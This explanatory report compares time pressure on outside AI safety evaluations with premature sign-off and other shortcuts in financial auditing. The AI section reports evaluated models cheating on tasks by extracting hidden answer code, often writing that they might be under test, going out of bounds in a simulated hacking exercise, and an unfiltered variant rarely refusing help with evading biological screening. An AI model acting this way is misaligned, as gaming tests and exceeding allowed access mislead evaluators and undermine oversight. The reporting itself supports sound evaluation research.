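# Deadline pressure and the rigor of third-party AI risk assessments

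## Outside assessment of AI models and two kinds of time pressure

A third-party assessment is an examination of an AI model, or of its developer's safety practices, by an organisation outside the developer. Before OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had three days to test it for deception and sabotage, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Apollo found little misbehaviour, but it did not treat the low rates as substantial evidence about the model either way, partly because the model so often wrote that it might be in a test and partly because the time was so short. (A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and risks.)

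Outside evaluators often get only days or weeks to assess an AI model. The concern that too little time leads to poor checking is older than AI. Financial auditors also work to fixed hours and dates, and researchers have linked tight hours to premature sign-off, in which an auditor records a required step as complete without finishing it or doing another in its place. No known study has measured whether deadlines have a similar effect on people who evaluate AI models. Any comparison between the two jobs has to start with how each is done and whether working hours, calendar time or both are short.

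### Who does the assessing and who sets the dates

Much of the published work comes from a few organisations. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone cause a biological catastrophe. Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack writer miclchen, lists one-week testing windows for CAISI on two of Anthropic's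 Claude models.

These bodies need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer decides when they can test it and what they can examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of one-off contracts, whose terms are rarely public, in which developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. In one case, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

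The assessment window is the time between an evaluator's first working access to a model and the date its findings are due. For a pre-release test, the launch date usually sets the deadline. The start depends on when the developer has something ready to share, normally a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from a particular point in training. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. So if training runs late and the launch date doesn't move, the outside evaluators have fewer days to test.

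### The stages of an assessment

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timeline for its assessment of a later OpenAI model. SecureBio gained access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions of the launch candidate on 6 November, and submitted its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

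The whole window was 18 days, but OpenAI had something to act on after four. The most consequential finding was that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. The evaluators had a week with the versions that arrived on 6 November.

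The work behind such dates involves about ten steps, and some of them can start long before the model arrives. The clearest case is scoping, in which evaluators choose which risks to examine and what kind of test would bear on them. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, describes working from specific pathways to harm. For example, if the worry is an inexperienced criminal, the test prompts should read as though an inexperienced person wrote them. The choice of method also affects how long testing takes. Automated question sets are quick, while red teaming (experts probing the model by hand) and studies that compare people working with and without AI are slow. AISI also runs its tests periodically on models that are already public, so that it has comparison figures before a new model comes in.

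Evaluators then need access to the model and supporting material. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, SecureBio's term for a variant without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a setup guide for its agent software.

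Evaluators can write a new test before this point, but they do some of the adapting afterward, because they can't know whether the test works on the new model until they try it. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI built a test around recent cases of models attacking real open-source software projects. It placed the model in a simulated hacking exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and other AI models played the part of the outside world. OpenAI reports that the model went out of bounds in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. An evaluator with time for only one version of the instructions would not have seen how much this small change in wording affected the model's behavior.

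Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools or further training. It has to wait for the model, or at least for a close relative, because the prompt that got the best out of the last model may not suit this one. AISI lists several methods:

- rewriting prompts and adjusting settings such as how varied the model's answers are
- training the model further on the kind of task in question
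- getting round the safeguards that hide an ability
- building scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools or lets it try repeatedly

AISI conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user might. But evaluators will overstate a model's ability if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. It left open how much tuning to do for each model in the time available.

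Running the tests requires access to the model, machine time and staff. Apollo's work on GPT-6 Astra included one simulated research task with 10,000 baseline runs and 20,000 control runs, but Apollo had high-throughput access to a checkpoint with visible reasoning for only two of its three days. More staff would not have made OpenAI's servers respond faster. Running the tests may still be the smaller part of the job. AISI estimated that its lightest, fully automated tier of testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting.

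Evaluators read transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, to find out what a score means, because a model can pass for a bad reason. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol as part of its work estimating models' "time horizons", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

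To check the anomalies, METR then had to decide how to count the cheating. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if the cheating attempts counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, which is well past the range where METR trusts its own tasks. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to call any of these a robust measurement. It relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. Nobody could have allowed for this problem in the schedule, because it came from the model's behaviour and emerged after the data were in.

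Some unexpected results are still unexplained when the time for testing runs out. In AISI's simulated hacking exercise, GPT-6 Astra often reasoned that its surroundings might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If the model attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much less alarming. AISI was still running experiments on this question when OpenAI published the system card.

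Evaluators can draft the methods part of a report early, but the findings have to wait. The developer then reviews the text. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before publishing their work, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says the review is meant to check confidentiality and factual accuracy. Publication sometimes comes after the model's release. SecureBio's summary appeared 15 days after GPT-6.2 Astra was released, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared after 14 days. This delay affects outside readers more than the developer, which had SecureBio's final report four days before launch.

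### How a financial audit runs

In a financial audit, an outside accountant examines a company's accounts and issues a formal opinion on whether they give a fair picture. The audit too begins with planning. The team decides where the accounts are most likely to be wrong and writes a list of procedures to check those areas, such as asking the bank to confirm the cash balance, watching the company count its stock, and tracing a sample of invoices to deliveries.

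The manager gives each procedure a budget in hours, often based on how long it took last year and how many hours the fee will cover. A junior staff member carries out the procedure, files the evidence in the working papers, and signs and dates the entry to show that the work is complete. A more senior person reviews the papers, asks questions, and may send the work back. The partner in charge signs the opinion, which is due on a date the audit team does not choose. In the United States, for example, the largest listed companies must file their audited annual accounts within 60 days of the end of the financial year.

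Much of this has a counterpart in AI evaluation. Scoping resembles audit planning, tests resemble procedures, and a launch date can pressure an evaluator much as a filing date pressures an auditor. But auditors sign off on each step, so researchers can ask specifically whether an auditor did the work they signed for. AI assessments have no settled equivalent of this signature. Even the standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are nascent, according to Brundage and colleagues.

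A company adds to its ledgers all year, so financial auditors commonly do part of their testing before the year ends. The final version of an AI model, however, may exist for only a short time before its launch.

### Time budget pressure and deadline pressure

Time budget pressure comes from having too few allotted hours for the work. Deadline pressure comes from a fixed date by which the work must end. Either can occur without the other, but people tend to conflate them because a rushed team often has both.

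Suppose a set of tests needs 200 hours of careful staff work. Two evaluators who each work 40 hours a week have 480 hours over six weeks, which is more than enough. If their manager allots only 120 hours to the tests because they are also needed on another project, they are under time budget pressure. If the manager allots the full 200 hours but the evaluators get access on a Monday and must deliver findings that Friday, they can work only 80 hours. They are then under deadline pressure, even though the budget is adequate.

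The two teams need different remedies. A later due date would help the first team only if someone also allotted more hours. Three more colleagues could make up the 200 hours for the second team, but they would help less with steps that have to happen in sequence. If a test takes three days of machine time and nobody can read the transcripts until it ends, a larger team would still spend most of those days waiting.

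Auditors face the same two kinds of time pressure. One auditor may have 20 hours for a step that needs 30, even with no filing deadline near. Another may have enough hours for the step but not receive the client's records until two days before the opinion is due.

AI evaluators mostly disclose how much calendar time they had. Readers can't tell from Apollo's three-day deadline how many people worked on GPT-6 Astra or for how many hours. The auditing findings on premature sign-off mostly concern budgets of hours, so applying them to AI evaluations means extending them from tight hour budgets to tight deadlines.

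### Limits that more time would not remove

An assessment may be superficial for reasons other than haste. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists lack of access, too few resources, and findings that have little influence on decisions as separate reasons outside evaluation can achieve little.

Limited access is the constraint most easily confused with limited time. Apollo compared how often GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested with the rate for GPT-5.5, an older model, because Apollo had no access to the chain of thought of the more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. More time with the same permissions would not have closed that gap. Assessors can also have ample time but limited access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which six Apollo staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months. That is generous compared with three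 days, but rules still limit what they can access.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or in credit for using its models, and says that no payment depends on the result. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Payment can ease time budget pressure by funding more staff hours, but it can't by itself change a launch date. It may also give an assessor a reason to keep the developer happy, however much time the assessor has.

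An assessor's independence depends on who controls its conclusions. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR had an informal understanding that the review was a check for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

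## Premature sign-off and the other shortcuts auditors take

Poor access and dependence on the client can weaken an assessment before work begins, and shortcuts weaken it during the work. Researchers have studied these shortcuts most closely among financial auditors.

### What counts as premature sign-off

Premature sign-off is when an auditor signs for an unfinished step in the audit programme (the approved list of procedures), no other step covers the same work, and the auditor doesn't note the omission. *Auditor Responses to Cost Controls* (Pierce and Sweeney, 2003) uses this definition, and its wording has hardly changed since the 1970s. The false record does as much harm as the missing work, because the partner who signs the opinion did not watch the junior staff count the stock and relies on the signed programme to know what they checked.

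For example, suppose the audit programme tells a junior auditor to get a letter from the client's bank confirming the cash balance, and the letter never comes.

The junior might replace the step, for instance by having the bank confirm the balance through its own secure website. That isn't premature sign-off, because another step now checks the same thing. But the junior has to judge whether a substitute is adequate, and being short of time is a reason to accept a weak one, such as a statement printed out by the client, who could have altered it. If the junior records the substitution, a reviewer can decide whether it is adequate.

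The junior might also skip the step openly, leaving it unsigned and explaining why. That isn't premature sign-off either, however much it weakens the audit. Pierce and Sweeney count an approved cut in the programme as a useful response to a tight budget, and 20% of the auditors they surveyed got one at least sometimes.

A step the auditor misunderstood is harder to classify. The junior may think the letter should come from the client's finance department, get one from there, and sign. The definition doesn't mention intent, so read literally it covers this case. *The Effects of Time Budget Pressure and Intentionality on Audit Supervisors' Response* (Hyatt and Taylor, 2013) uses the term "false sign-off" for both deliberate and confused cases. Both mislead the partner equally, but surveys will mostly miss the confused ones, because people who believe they did the work won't report skipping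 it. More hours might not prevent these cases either, if the instructions were unclear.

Finally, the junior may think the letter is pointless because the last five came back clean. Signing for the step without doing it is premature sign-off, and this seems to be one of the most common kinds. Raghunathan surveyed staff at the eight largest American firms in *Premature Signing-Off of Audit Procedures* (1991). The reasons they gave most often were that the auditor thought the step inessential or lacked time. In Willett and Page's *A survey of time budget pressure and irregular auditing practices* (1996), newly qualified British accountants gave similar reasons for considering shortcuts. About 61% cited budget pressure, 41% unimportant work and 30% boring work. Past clean results are a poor reason to skip a check meant to find out whether something has changed, though the auditor may be right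 that the step is useless.

### The wider family of quality-reducing acts

Premature sign-off is one of several acts that reduce audit quality. In most of the others, the auditor does some work, but less or worse than the signature implies.

One shortcut is to accept a weak explanation from the client. If profit margins jump from 20% to 30% and the finance director credits better purchasing, an auditor should ask to see the new contracts. An auditor in a hurry may write down the answer without checking it.

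Another shortcut is to test fewer items than planned. If 3% of a company's invoices contain an error, a random sample of 60 has about an 84% chance of including at least one bad invoice, while a sample of 40 has about a 70% chance. That reduction may be acceptable if the auditor records the smaller sample, but if the audit papers still list 60, readers won't know that the test was weaker than planned.

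Replacing awkward items in a sample can do more damage than using a smaller sample. An auditor who draws an invoice with no delivery note may swap it for one with complete paperwork. If the missing notes are a sign of false sales, the auditor has removed the items that would have revealed them, and a larger sample chosen the same way would not help.

Auditors can also review documents superficially, for example by skimming the first page of a long loan agreement and recording that they reviewed it. If the review is superficial enough, this amounts to premature sign-off, because the auditor has recorded work that was effectively not done.

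Pierce and Sweeney asked Irish auditors how often they did these things, on a scale from "never" to "nearly always". The table gives the share who answered "sometimes" or more often.

| Act | At least sometimes |
|---|---|
| Accepted a weak explanation from the client | 43% |
| Reviewed client documents superficially | 43% |
| Favoured less troublesome items when choosing a sample | 36% |
| Relied on the client's own work more than they thought appropriate | 31% |
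| Failed to research an accounting principle | 29% |
| Copied last year's documentation without allowing for changes | 29% |
| Signed off a step prematurely | 24% |
| Did less work on a step than they thought reasonable | 21% |
| Cut a sample without noting it | 15% |
| Left a required procedure incomplete in some other way | 12% |
| Documented less than the firm considered acceptable | 10% |

Every respondent admitted to committing at least one of the acts, if only rarely, and 84% admitted to committing at least one sometimes. Auditors who signed off prematurely more often also tended to commit every other act in the table more often, though the correlations were modest, between about 0.2 and 0.4.

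### How many auditors admit to it

In 1976 John Grant Rhode, a professor at the University of California at Berkeley, approached 4,888 certified accountants in the United States for the first large survey. Of those who volunteered, 2,016 had the required two years of auditing experience, and 1,526 of them completed his questionnaire. He asked whether they had "ever signed off a required audit step" that no other step covered, "without completing the work or noting the omission of procedures". Of those still in public accounting, 58% said yes, as did 60% of those who had left.

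That figure is high, but the question covered respondents' whole careers. About four in five of those who said yes also said they had done it fewer than ten times and were satisfied with the examination as a whole.

Irish surveys from the 1990s found similar or higher rates. In 1999, Pierce and Sweeney sent questionnaires to every second- and third-year trainee in four of the country's five biggest audit firms, and 130 of 316 replied. They used almost the same question as Rhode, but asked how often. Only 28% answered "never", 48% said "rarely" and 24% said at least sometimes. The Irish figure comparable to Rhode's 58% is therefore 72%, even though the trainees had been in the job for three years at most. The second-years reported about as many shortcuts as the third-years, which suggests people pick up the habit early.

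A few years earlier, Otley and Pierce had surveyed more senior trainees at largely the same firms. Pierce and Sweeney report that 40% of that group said they never signed off prematurely. The average frequency of premature sign-off was nearly identical in the two surveys, because more people did it in the later one but fewer did it often. Over the same period, the share who at least sometimes cut quality specifically to meet a tight budget fell from 36% to 19%. Pierce and Sweeney infer that something other than tight budgets was sustaining premature sign-off. But Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, found that shortcuts and under-reporting became much more frequent as auditors came to see their budgets as close to unattainable.

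Results from other countries vary widely. Pierce and Sweeney cite two studies that used the same question as the Irish surveys. In a 1996 American study, 75% of auditors said they never signed off prematurely, compared with 92% in a 2001 French study. But the French auditors scored higher than the Irish on a combined measure of four other shortcuts, including superficial reviews and accepting weak client explanations, so the 92% figure may not mean they were more careful. They may have finished more steps but done them worse, or described the same conduct differently.

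*A Survey of Time Budget Pressure and Reduced Audit Quality* (Coram, Ng and Woodliff, 2003) found that auditors in Australia were under heavy time budget pressure, which occasionally led to acts that reduced audit quality, according to a later summary in *The impact of time budget and time deadline pressures on audit behaviour* (Nehme, Michael and Haslam, 2022).

Nehme and colleagues surveyed staff at every level up to partner at the four biggest audit firms in the UK, and obtained 145 usable replies from 167 questionnaires (87%). Respondents rated statements about auditors in general from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). The statement that auditors sign off required steps prematurely under budget pressure averaged 3.17, close to the "no opinion" midpoint. A blunter statement, that auditors on a tight budget record checks they never performed, averaged 3.89, so respondents tended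 to disagree with it.

Those averages don't show what share of auditors take shortcuts. A score near 3 could mean that nearly everyone had no opinion or that the firms' staff were sharply divided. The two statements also describe much the same conduct, and respondents may have rejected the second more firmly because it sounds more like fraud. Trainees disagreed with it more (4.19) than experienced auditors (3.72). Nehme and colleagues suggest that experienced staff had seen or suspected such cases when reviewing trainees' work, but trainees may also have been defending themselves.

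Some surveys asked separately about time budgets and deadlines. In Rhode's, 22% of practising accountants said they had signed off prematurely because of the time budget, and 12% because of a deadline set by the client. American auditors in *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure* also linked lower audit quality more to tight budgets than to tight deadlines, although the senior auditors felt deadline pressure more often. Nehme and colleagues found little difference, with recording unperformed checks averaging 3.97 for tight deadlines and 3.89 for tight budgets. On balance, auditors blame deadlines less than tight time budgets. These answers are people's opinions about their reasons, which are weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the pressure.

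### What self-reports can and cannot show

In surveys in several countries, ordinary staff at large firms have admitted to signing for unfinished work. Auditors can lose their jobs for this, so it is hard to see why many would admit to it falsely. Their admissions are good evidence that the practice occurs and is not confined to a few rogue auditors.

The rates are much less certain, because people may understate how often they take shortcuts themselves. In the Irish survey of 1999, 28% said they never signed off prematurely, but only 6% thought that auditors in general never did. Pierce and Sweeney note that researchers often treat answers about other people as a guide to the respondent's own behaviour, which would put the true rate above the admitted one. But answers about others can overstate the rate. If one person in a team of ten signs off early and the other nine know it, all ten can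 truthfully say that it happens. Auditors may also overestimate how much their colleagues cheat and then feel pressure to do the same.

Bernardi and Arnold (1996), in *Auditor Underreporting and Premature Sign-Off*, asked auditors what a fictional colleague would do, so that they didn't have to confess directly. They argued that people tend to imagine others choosing as they would themselves. Asking indirectly makes honest answers easier to give, but the results are guesses about an invented person.

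Words such as "sometimes" have no fixed meaning either. One auditor may use it for two steps a year and another for two a week, so no one can estimate from these surveys what fraction of sign-offs are false.

The surveys also can't show how much damage the shortcuts do. Auditors seem to take them mostly where they think little is at stake. Respondents to the UK survey tended to agree that premature sign-off happens mostly in low-risk areas. In Ireland, 26% of respondents thought it happened at least sometimes in the audit of cash, compared with 58% for checking expenses against receipts and 63% for testing the client's internal controls. If these auditors judge risk well, most of the skipped work would have revealed nothing important. But internal controls are the client's safeguards against error and fraud, and auditors often rely on them when deciding how much else to check, so skipping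 a test of controls can affect other parts of the audit.

*Auditors' Self-Assessment of Engagement Quality and the Role of Stakeholder Priority* (Che, Myllymäki and Svanström, 2023) provides some evidence that auditors' answers about shortcuts are meaningful. At a large firm in Sweden, the shortcuts that auditors admitted to were related to how they rated the overall quality of the same audits. However, auditors reported both measures themselves, and neither shows whether the accounts were wrong.

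### How unrecorded hours keep a budget too small

Some auditors who run out of hours finish all the work but hide how long it took, which is called under-reporting of time. They may work evenings without recording them, book the hours to a general code such as training, or charge them to another client.

Underreporting hours does damage later, though it looks harmless, even generous, because this year's audit is complete. Suppose an audit is budgeted at 100 hours but needs 120. If the team works 120 hours and records 100, the manager sees a job that came in exactly on budget.

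The manager then uses that record to budget 100 hours again for the following year. If the client hasn't changed, the work still needs 120, so the next team also starts 20 hours short. The firm may quote a fee based on the 100 hours, which makes the budget harder to raise.

Suppose the client wants a discount and the manager trims 5% from a budget that the team apparently met without trouble. That leaves 95 hours, and the gap grows to 25. A new auditor who won't work unpaid can either overrun the budget and look slower than colleagues who seemed to meet it, or cut 25 of the 120 hours, about a fifth of the work. If the first team had recorded all 120 hours, the manager would have seen a 20% overrun and could have added staff time, asked for a higher fee or removed low-value steps from the programme.

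The gap in this example is larger than usual. Irish auditors in 1999 hid about 5.4 hours for every 100 they charged correctly, down from 10.9 in the earlier survey by Otley and Pierce. Of those 5.4 hours, they worked about 3.3 in their own time and charged 1.8 to non-chargeable codes and 0.4 to other clients. Charging hours to another client distorts both audits' budgets, because the other client's audit then seems to need more time than it does.

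Under-reporting of hours is common, and auditors admit to it more readily than to premature sign-off. In Rhode's survey, 55% of respondents said they dealt with time pressure by finishing work in their own time without recording it. In the UK, Nehme and colleagues found clear agreement that auditors on tight budgets do this (an average of 2.01, where lower scores mean stronger agreement), and even clearer agreement that they should never under-report (1.69). Nehme and colleagues warn that the missing hours give firms a false picture of the staff hours and expertise each audit needs.

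Bernardi and Arnold's experiment shows how strongly auditors expect colleagues to choose hidden hours over skipped work. They gave 494 managers and senior auditors, from 40 American offices of five large firms, a story about an auditor who is checking a client's inventory. The budget turns out to be too small. The auditor asks for more time and the supervisor refuses. Each participant divided 100 points among four possible outcomes according to how likely they were. On average they gave:

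- 33 points to finishing the work and recording all the extra hours
- 41 to finishing it and recording some of them
- about 19 to finishing it and recording none of them
- 7 to stopping when the budget ran out and signing off

Participants therefore saw a two-in-three chance of a false record but only about a one-in-fifteen chance of unfinished work. The options didn't include openly leaving the step unfinished, so the experiment can't show how many auditors would have preferred that.

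When the story described the fictional auditor as someone who often had trouble meeting budgets, participants gave more points to partial under-reporting (44 against 39) and the same number to premature sign-off. People may hide hours to protect a reputation for efficiency. *Underreporting and premature sign‐off in public accounting* is consistent with this, since it found that accountants who expected a reward were more likely to under-report, but that the expectation did not predict premature sign-off.

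Bernardi and Arnold argue that under-reporting could lead to premature sign-off later on, because it produces budgets that nobody can meet honestly. None of these surveys followed one client's budget from year to year, so this link is an inference. In Pierce and Sweeney's data, auditors who hid more hours were not noticeably more likely to sign off prematurely (the correlation was 0.07). This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the auditor who hides hours may not be the one who later has to work within the resulting budget.

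### What supervisors and firms do about it

A reviewer who notices a false sign-off can correct the work and report it to someone senior. Hyatt and Taylor studied the decision to report by giving audit supervisors a case in which a staff member had committed false sign-off. They varied the budget pressure on the job and whether the staff member had acted deliberately or from confusion. Supervisors were less likely to say they would report the act when budget pressure was high, and more likely when the act was deliberate.

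If supervisors act as they said they would, the firm will hear least about false sign-offs on the jobs with the tightest budgets, where it most needs to know about them. A manager who looks at the time records and reported incidents could then conclude that a badly underfunded audit went well. The supervisors' reluctance to report is understandable, since a junior with an impossible budget does seem less to blame. The experiment measured what supervisors said they would do, and they may act differently in real cases.

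When asked what happened after someone discovered an omitted step, 291 of Rhode's respondents said that the auditor had to go back and do it if it was necessary. Another 159 mentioned dismissal or departure, and 157 a reprimand or counselling, but 152 said that nothing happened because the reasons for the omission seemed good enough. More than 10% of all respondents said that a senior colleague had told them to sign for unfinished work, so reviewers sometimes contribute to premature sign-off themselves.

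A firm's culture also seems to matter. Svanberg and Öhman (2013), in *Auditors' time pressure*, surveyed auditors in Sweden and found fewer quality-reducing acts where auditors reported a stronger ethical environment and penalties for breaking ethical norms, and more where firms demanded obedience to authority. A likely reason is that staff who can't question orders find it hard to question a time budget. In a Swedish summary of the same work, *Tidspress, etisk kultur och revisionskvalitet* (2013), Öhman and Svanberg conclude that a firm's ethical culture matters more for audit quality than time pressure does.

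That conclusion challenges any explanation based on time pressure alone, though it rests on correlations in self-reported conduct. Penalties might reduce shortcuts or make auditors less willing to admit to them, and a survey would show the same drop either way. Firms with a strong ethical culture may also set more realistic time budgets. Svanberg and Öhman found that culture was related to budget pressure, but they found no sign that this pressure affected shortcuts indirectly through culture.

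Under-reporting followed a different pattern in the Swedish survey, rising with budget pressure but showing no relationship with ethical culture, perhaps because auditors regard unpaid work as a sacrifice rather than a lapse. How firms pay for overtime may have more influence. Bernardi and Arnold found that auditors expected fuller reporting of extra hours at firms that built overtime into base salaries than at firms that paid for overtime as reported or not at all.

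In a later study, Öhman and Svanberg (2020) found that managers and partners, not just junior staff, sometimes commit quality-reducing acts and expect only limited consequences for themselves. For three of the seven acts studied, auditors who considered the act especially serious were less likely to commit it, but there was no clear difference for the other four.

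## Whether time pressure causes the shortcuts

Time pressure causes shortcuts only if the same auditor, working on the same client, would take fewer with more time. Auditors who admit to shortcuts often blame tight time budgets, but surveys can't test whether they're right, because each auditor can report only what they did under the pressure they faced.

Other explanations fit the same answers. One is that weak auditors run over budget. Suppose two auditors each have 40 hours to check a client's stock, and one finishes in 38. The other works slowly, misreads the instructions, still has a third of the list left when the hours run out, and signs off on the rest without checking it. The slower auditor will report both a tight budget and a shortcut, though the budget was enough for a competent auditor.

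Difficult clients could also explain a link between tight time budgets and worse audits. A company with messy records takes longer to audit, so the budget feels tight, and the same mess gives the auditor more errors to miss and more chances to accept weak evidence. Tight budgets and worse work would then occur together even if the pressure had no effect of its own.

People may also blame time pressure for their own lapses because that is more comfortable than admitting they didn't make the effort. Software developers can use the same excuse. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers, including an investigation of failed projects in which the delivery date had affected the work 93% of the time. That figure means little without knowing how often delivery dates affected the work in successful projects.

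Sometimes bad work causes the time pressure. Kuutila and colleagues cite an observation that a program with too many defects can't leave testing, so careless programming early in a project causes a schedule crisis later. Similarly, auditors who plan a test badly may have to repeat it later, when they have no time for it.

An experiment can address these problems. If researchers randomly assign some auditors less time, weak auditors are equally likely to end up in either group. Everyone can assess the same fictional client, and the researchers can score the work instead of asking the auditors about it. But the experiment is less realistic than a real audit, because the task is short and nobody loses a job or a client over it.

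### Experiments with auditors

McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, gave auditors an inventory task and varied how long they had. With less time, they became less effective but more efficient.

These two results are compatible. Suppose an inventory list contains ten errors, and one auditor finds eight of them in four hours while another finds six in two hours. The hurried auditor finds three errors an hour instead of two, but misses four errors instead of two. A manager who looks at output per hour will think the shorter schedule worked well, but someone who relies on the audit opinion cares more about the errors still in the accounts.

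The harm from time pressure seems to depend on the task. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* describes a field experiment with 63 public accountants, which the researchers ran because earlier studies had disagreed. Time pressure made the accountants less effective, and the size of the effect varied with the complexity of the task. The researchers did not recruit firms or auditors at random, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other auditors. They also conceded that their way of varying complexity was imperfect, which makes it hard to say which tasks time pressure affects most.

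Not every experiment found harm. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, 67 accounting students played junior auditors who had found an issue that might or might not matter to the accounts. Most reported it, regardless of the deadline pressure or what their senior seemed to want. This is mildly reassuring, but reporting an issue takes far less time than finding one. The experiment was also small. If half the students had been under pressure, each group would have had about 33 students, but reliably detecting a fall in reporting from 80% to 60% requires about 80.

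A deadline can also affect auditors without leaving them short of time. Many companies announce their annual profit before the audit is finished, so an auditor who then finds a mistake has to ask the client to contradict its own press release. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* reports an experiment with audit partners and senior managers, who are much closer to the real decision than students are. Participants were less likely to recommend a correction if the company had already announced its earnings. The effect disappeared when the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, was actively involved in accounting issues and kept in touch with the auditors.

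So some of the harm people attribute to a late finish may come from the client's public commitment. Three more days would not reduce that harm much unless they came before the announcement.

Together, the experiments are good evidence that cutting the time for an audit can lower the quality of the work. They are weaker evidence that it causes premature sign-off, because an auditor who finds six errors instead of eight may have checked every line too fast and then truthfully signed off on having checked them all.

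The experiments also leave out unrecorded overtime, because participants have to stop when the time is up, so they may exaggerate the harm from tight time budgets. They model a fixed deadline better, although even then a real team can work late for several nights or borrow a colleague.

### When American companies had to file sooner

The best evidence from real audits comes from a change in US filing deadlines. Since 1970, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, had given listed companies 90 days after the end of the financial year to file their annual reports, including the audited accounts. The SEC's *Acceleration of Periodic Report Filing Dates* (2002) scheduled cuts to 75 days and then to 60 for companies with a public float (the market value of shares not held by insiders) of at least $75 million. That threshold exempted nearly half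 of all listed companies.

The SEC proposed shorter reporting deadlines, arguing that old information is worth less to investors. Of the 302 commenters, 20 were in favour, mainly investors and others who use the reports. The other 282, mainly companies, accountants and lawyers, objected to the size and speed of the change and warned that hurried reports could be less accurate. The SEC kept the 60-day target but phased it in.

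It later gave up part of the plan. Under the SEC's *Revisions to Accelerated Filer Definition and Accelerated Deadlines for Filing Periodic Reports* (2005), only companies with a float of $700 million or more had to meet the 60-day limit. These made up nearly 95% of the American stock market by value, and the SEC thought they had the staff and systems to cope. Many commenters replied that large companies are also more complicated. The deadlines ended up as follows, in days after the end of the financial year:

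| Public float | Years ending from December 2002 | From December 2003 | From December 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million or more | 90 | 75 | 60 |
| $75 million to $700 million | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Under $75 million | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The SEC shortened the deadline for some companies, based on their size, which comes close to an experiment. Weak auditors did not choose the shorter deadline, and companies with messy records could not easily avoid it. Researchers can compare how the accounts changed at companies that lost time with how they changed at companies that didn't.

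Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the shorter deadlines lowered the quality of reported earnings, which they interpreted as a sign of worse audits. The decline appeared only at companies where the new rule reduced the time between year-end and the auditor's report. A company whose auditor already finished in 65 days did not need to speed up when the limit fell from 90 to 75, while one whose auditor took 88 days had to finish 13 days sooner. If a general change in American accounting had caused the decline, it should have appeared at both companies.

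Among the companies that had to speed up, the effect was stronger for the smaller ones, and it was stronger for the first cut than for the second. Other studies found a similar pattern with different measures. *Accelerated Filing Deadlines, Internal Controls, and Financial Statement Quality* looked at when misstatements began, which is sensible because a company that corrects four years of accounts may have made the mistake only once, in the earliest year. New misstatements became more likely at the smaller companies after the cut to 75 days, but not at the large ones after either cut.

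Doyle and Magilke (2013), in *Decision Usefulness and Accelerated Filing Deadlines*, measured how useful investors found annual reports by the stock market's reaction to them. The reaction weakened for smaller companies when their filing deadline was shortened from 90 to 75 days, but it did not weaken for larger companies. This evidence about accuracy is indirect, since investors might react less because they trust a report less or because they have already heard most of what is in it.

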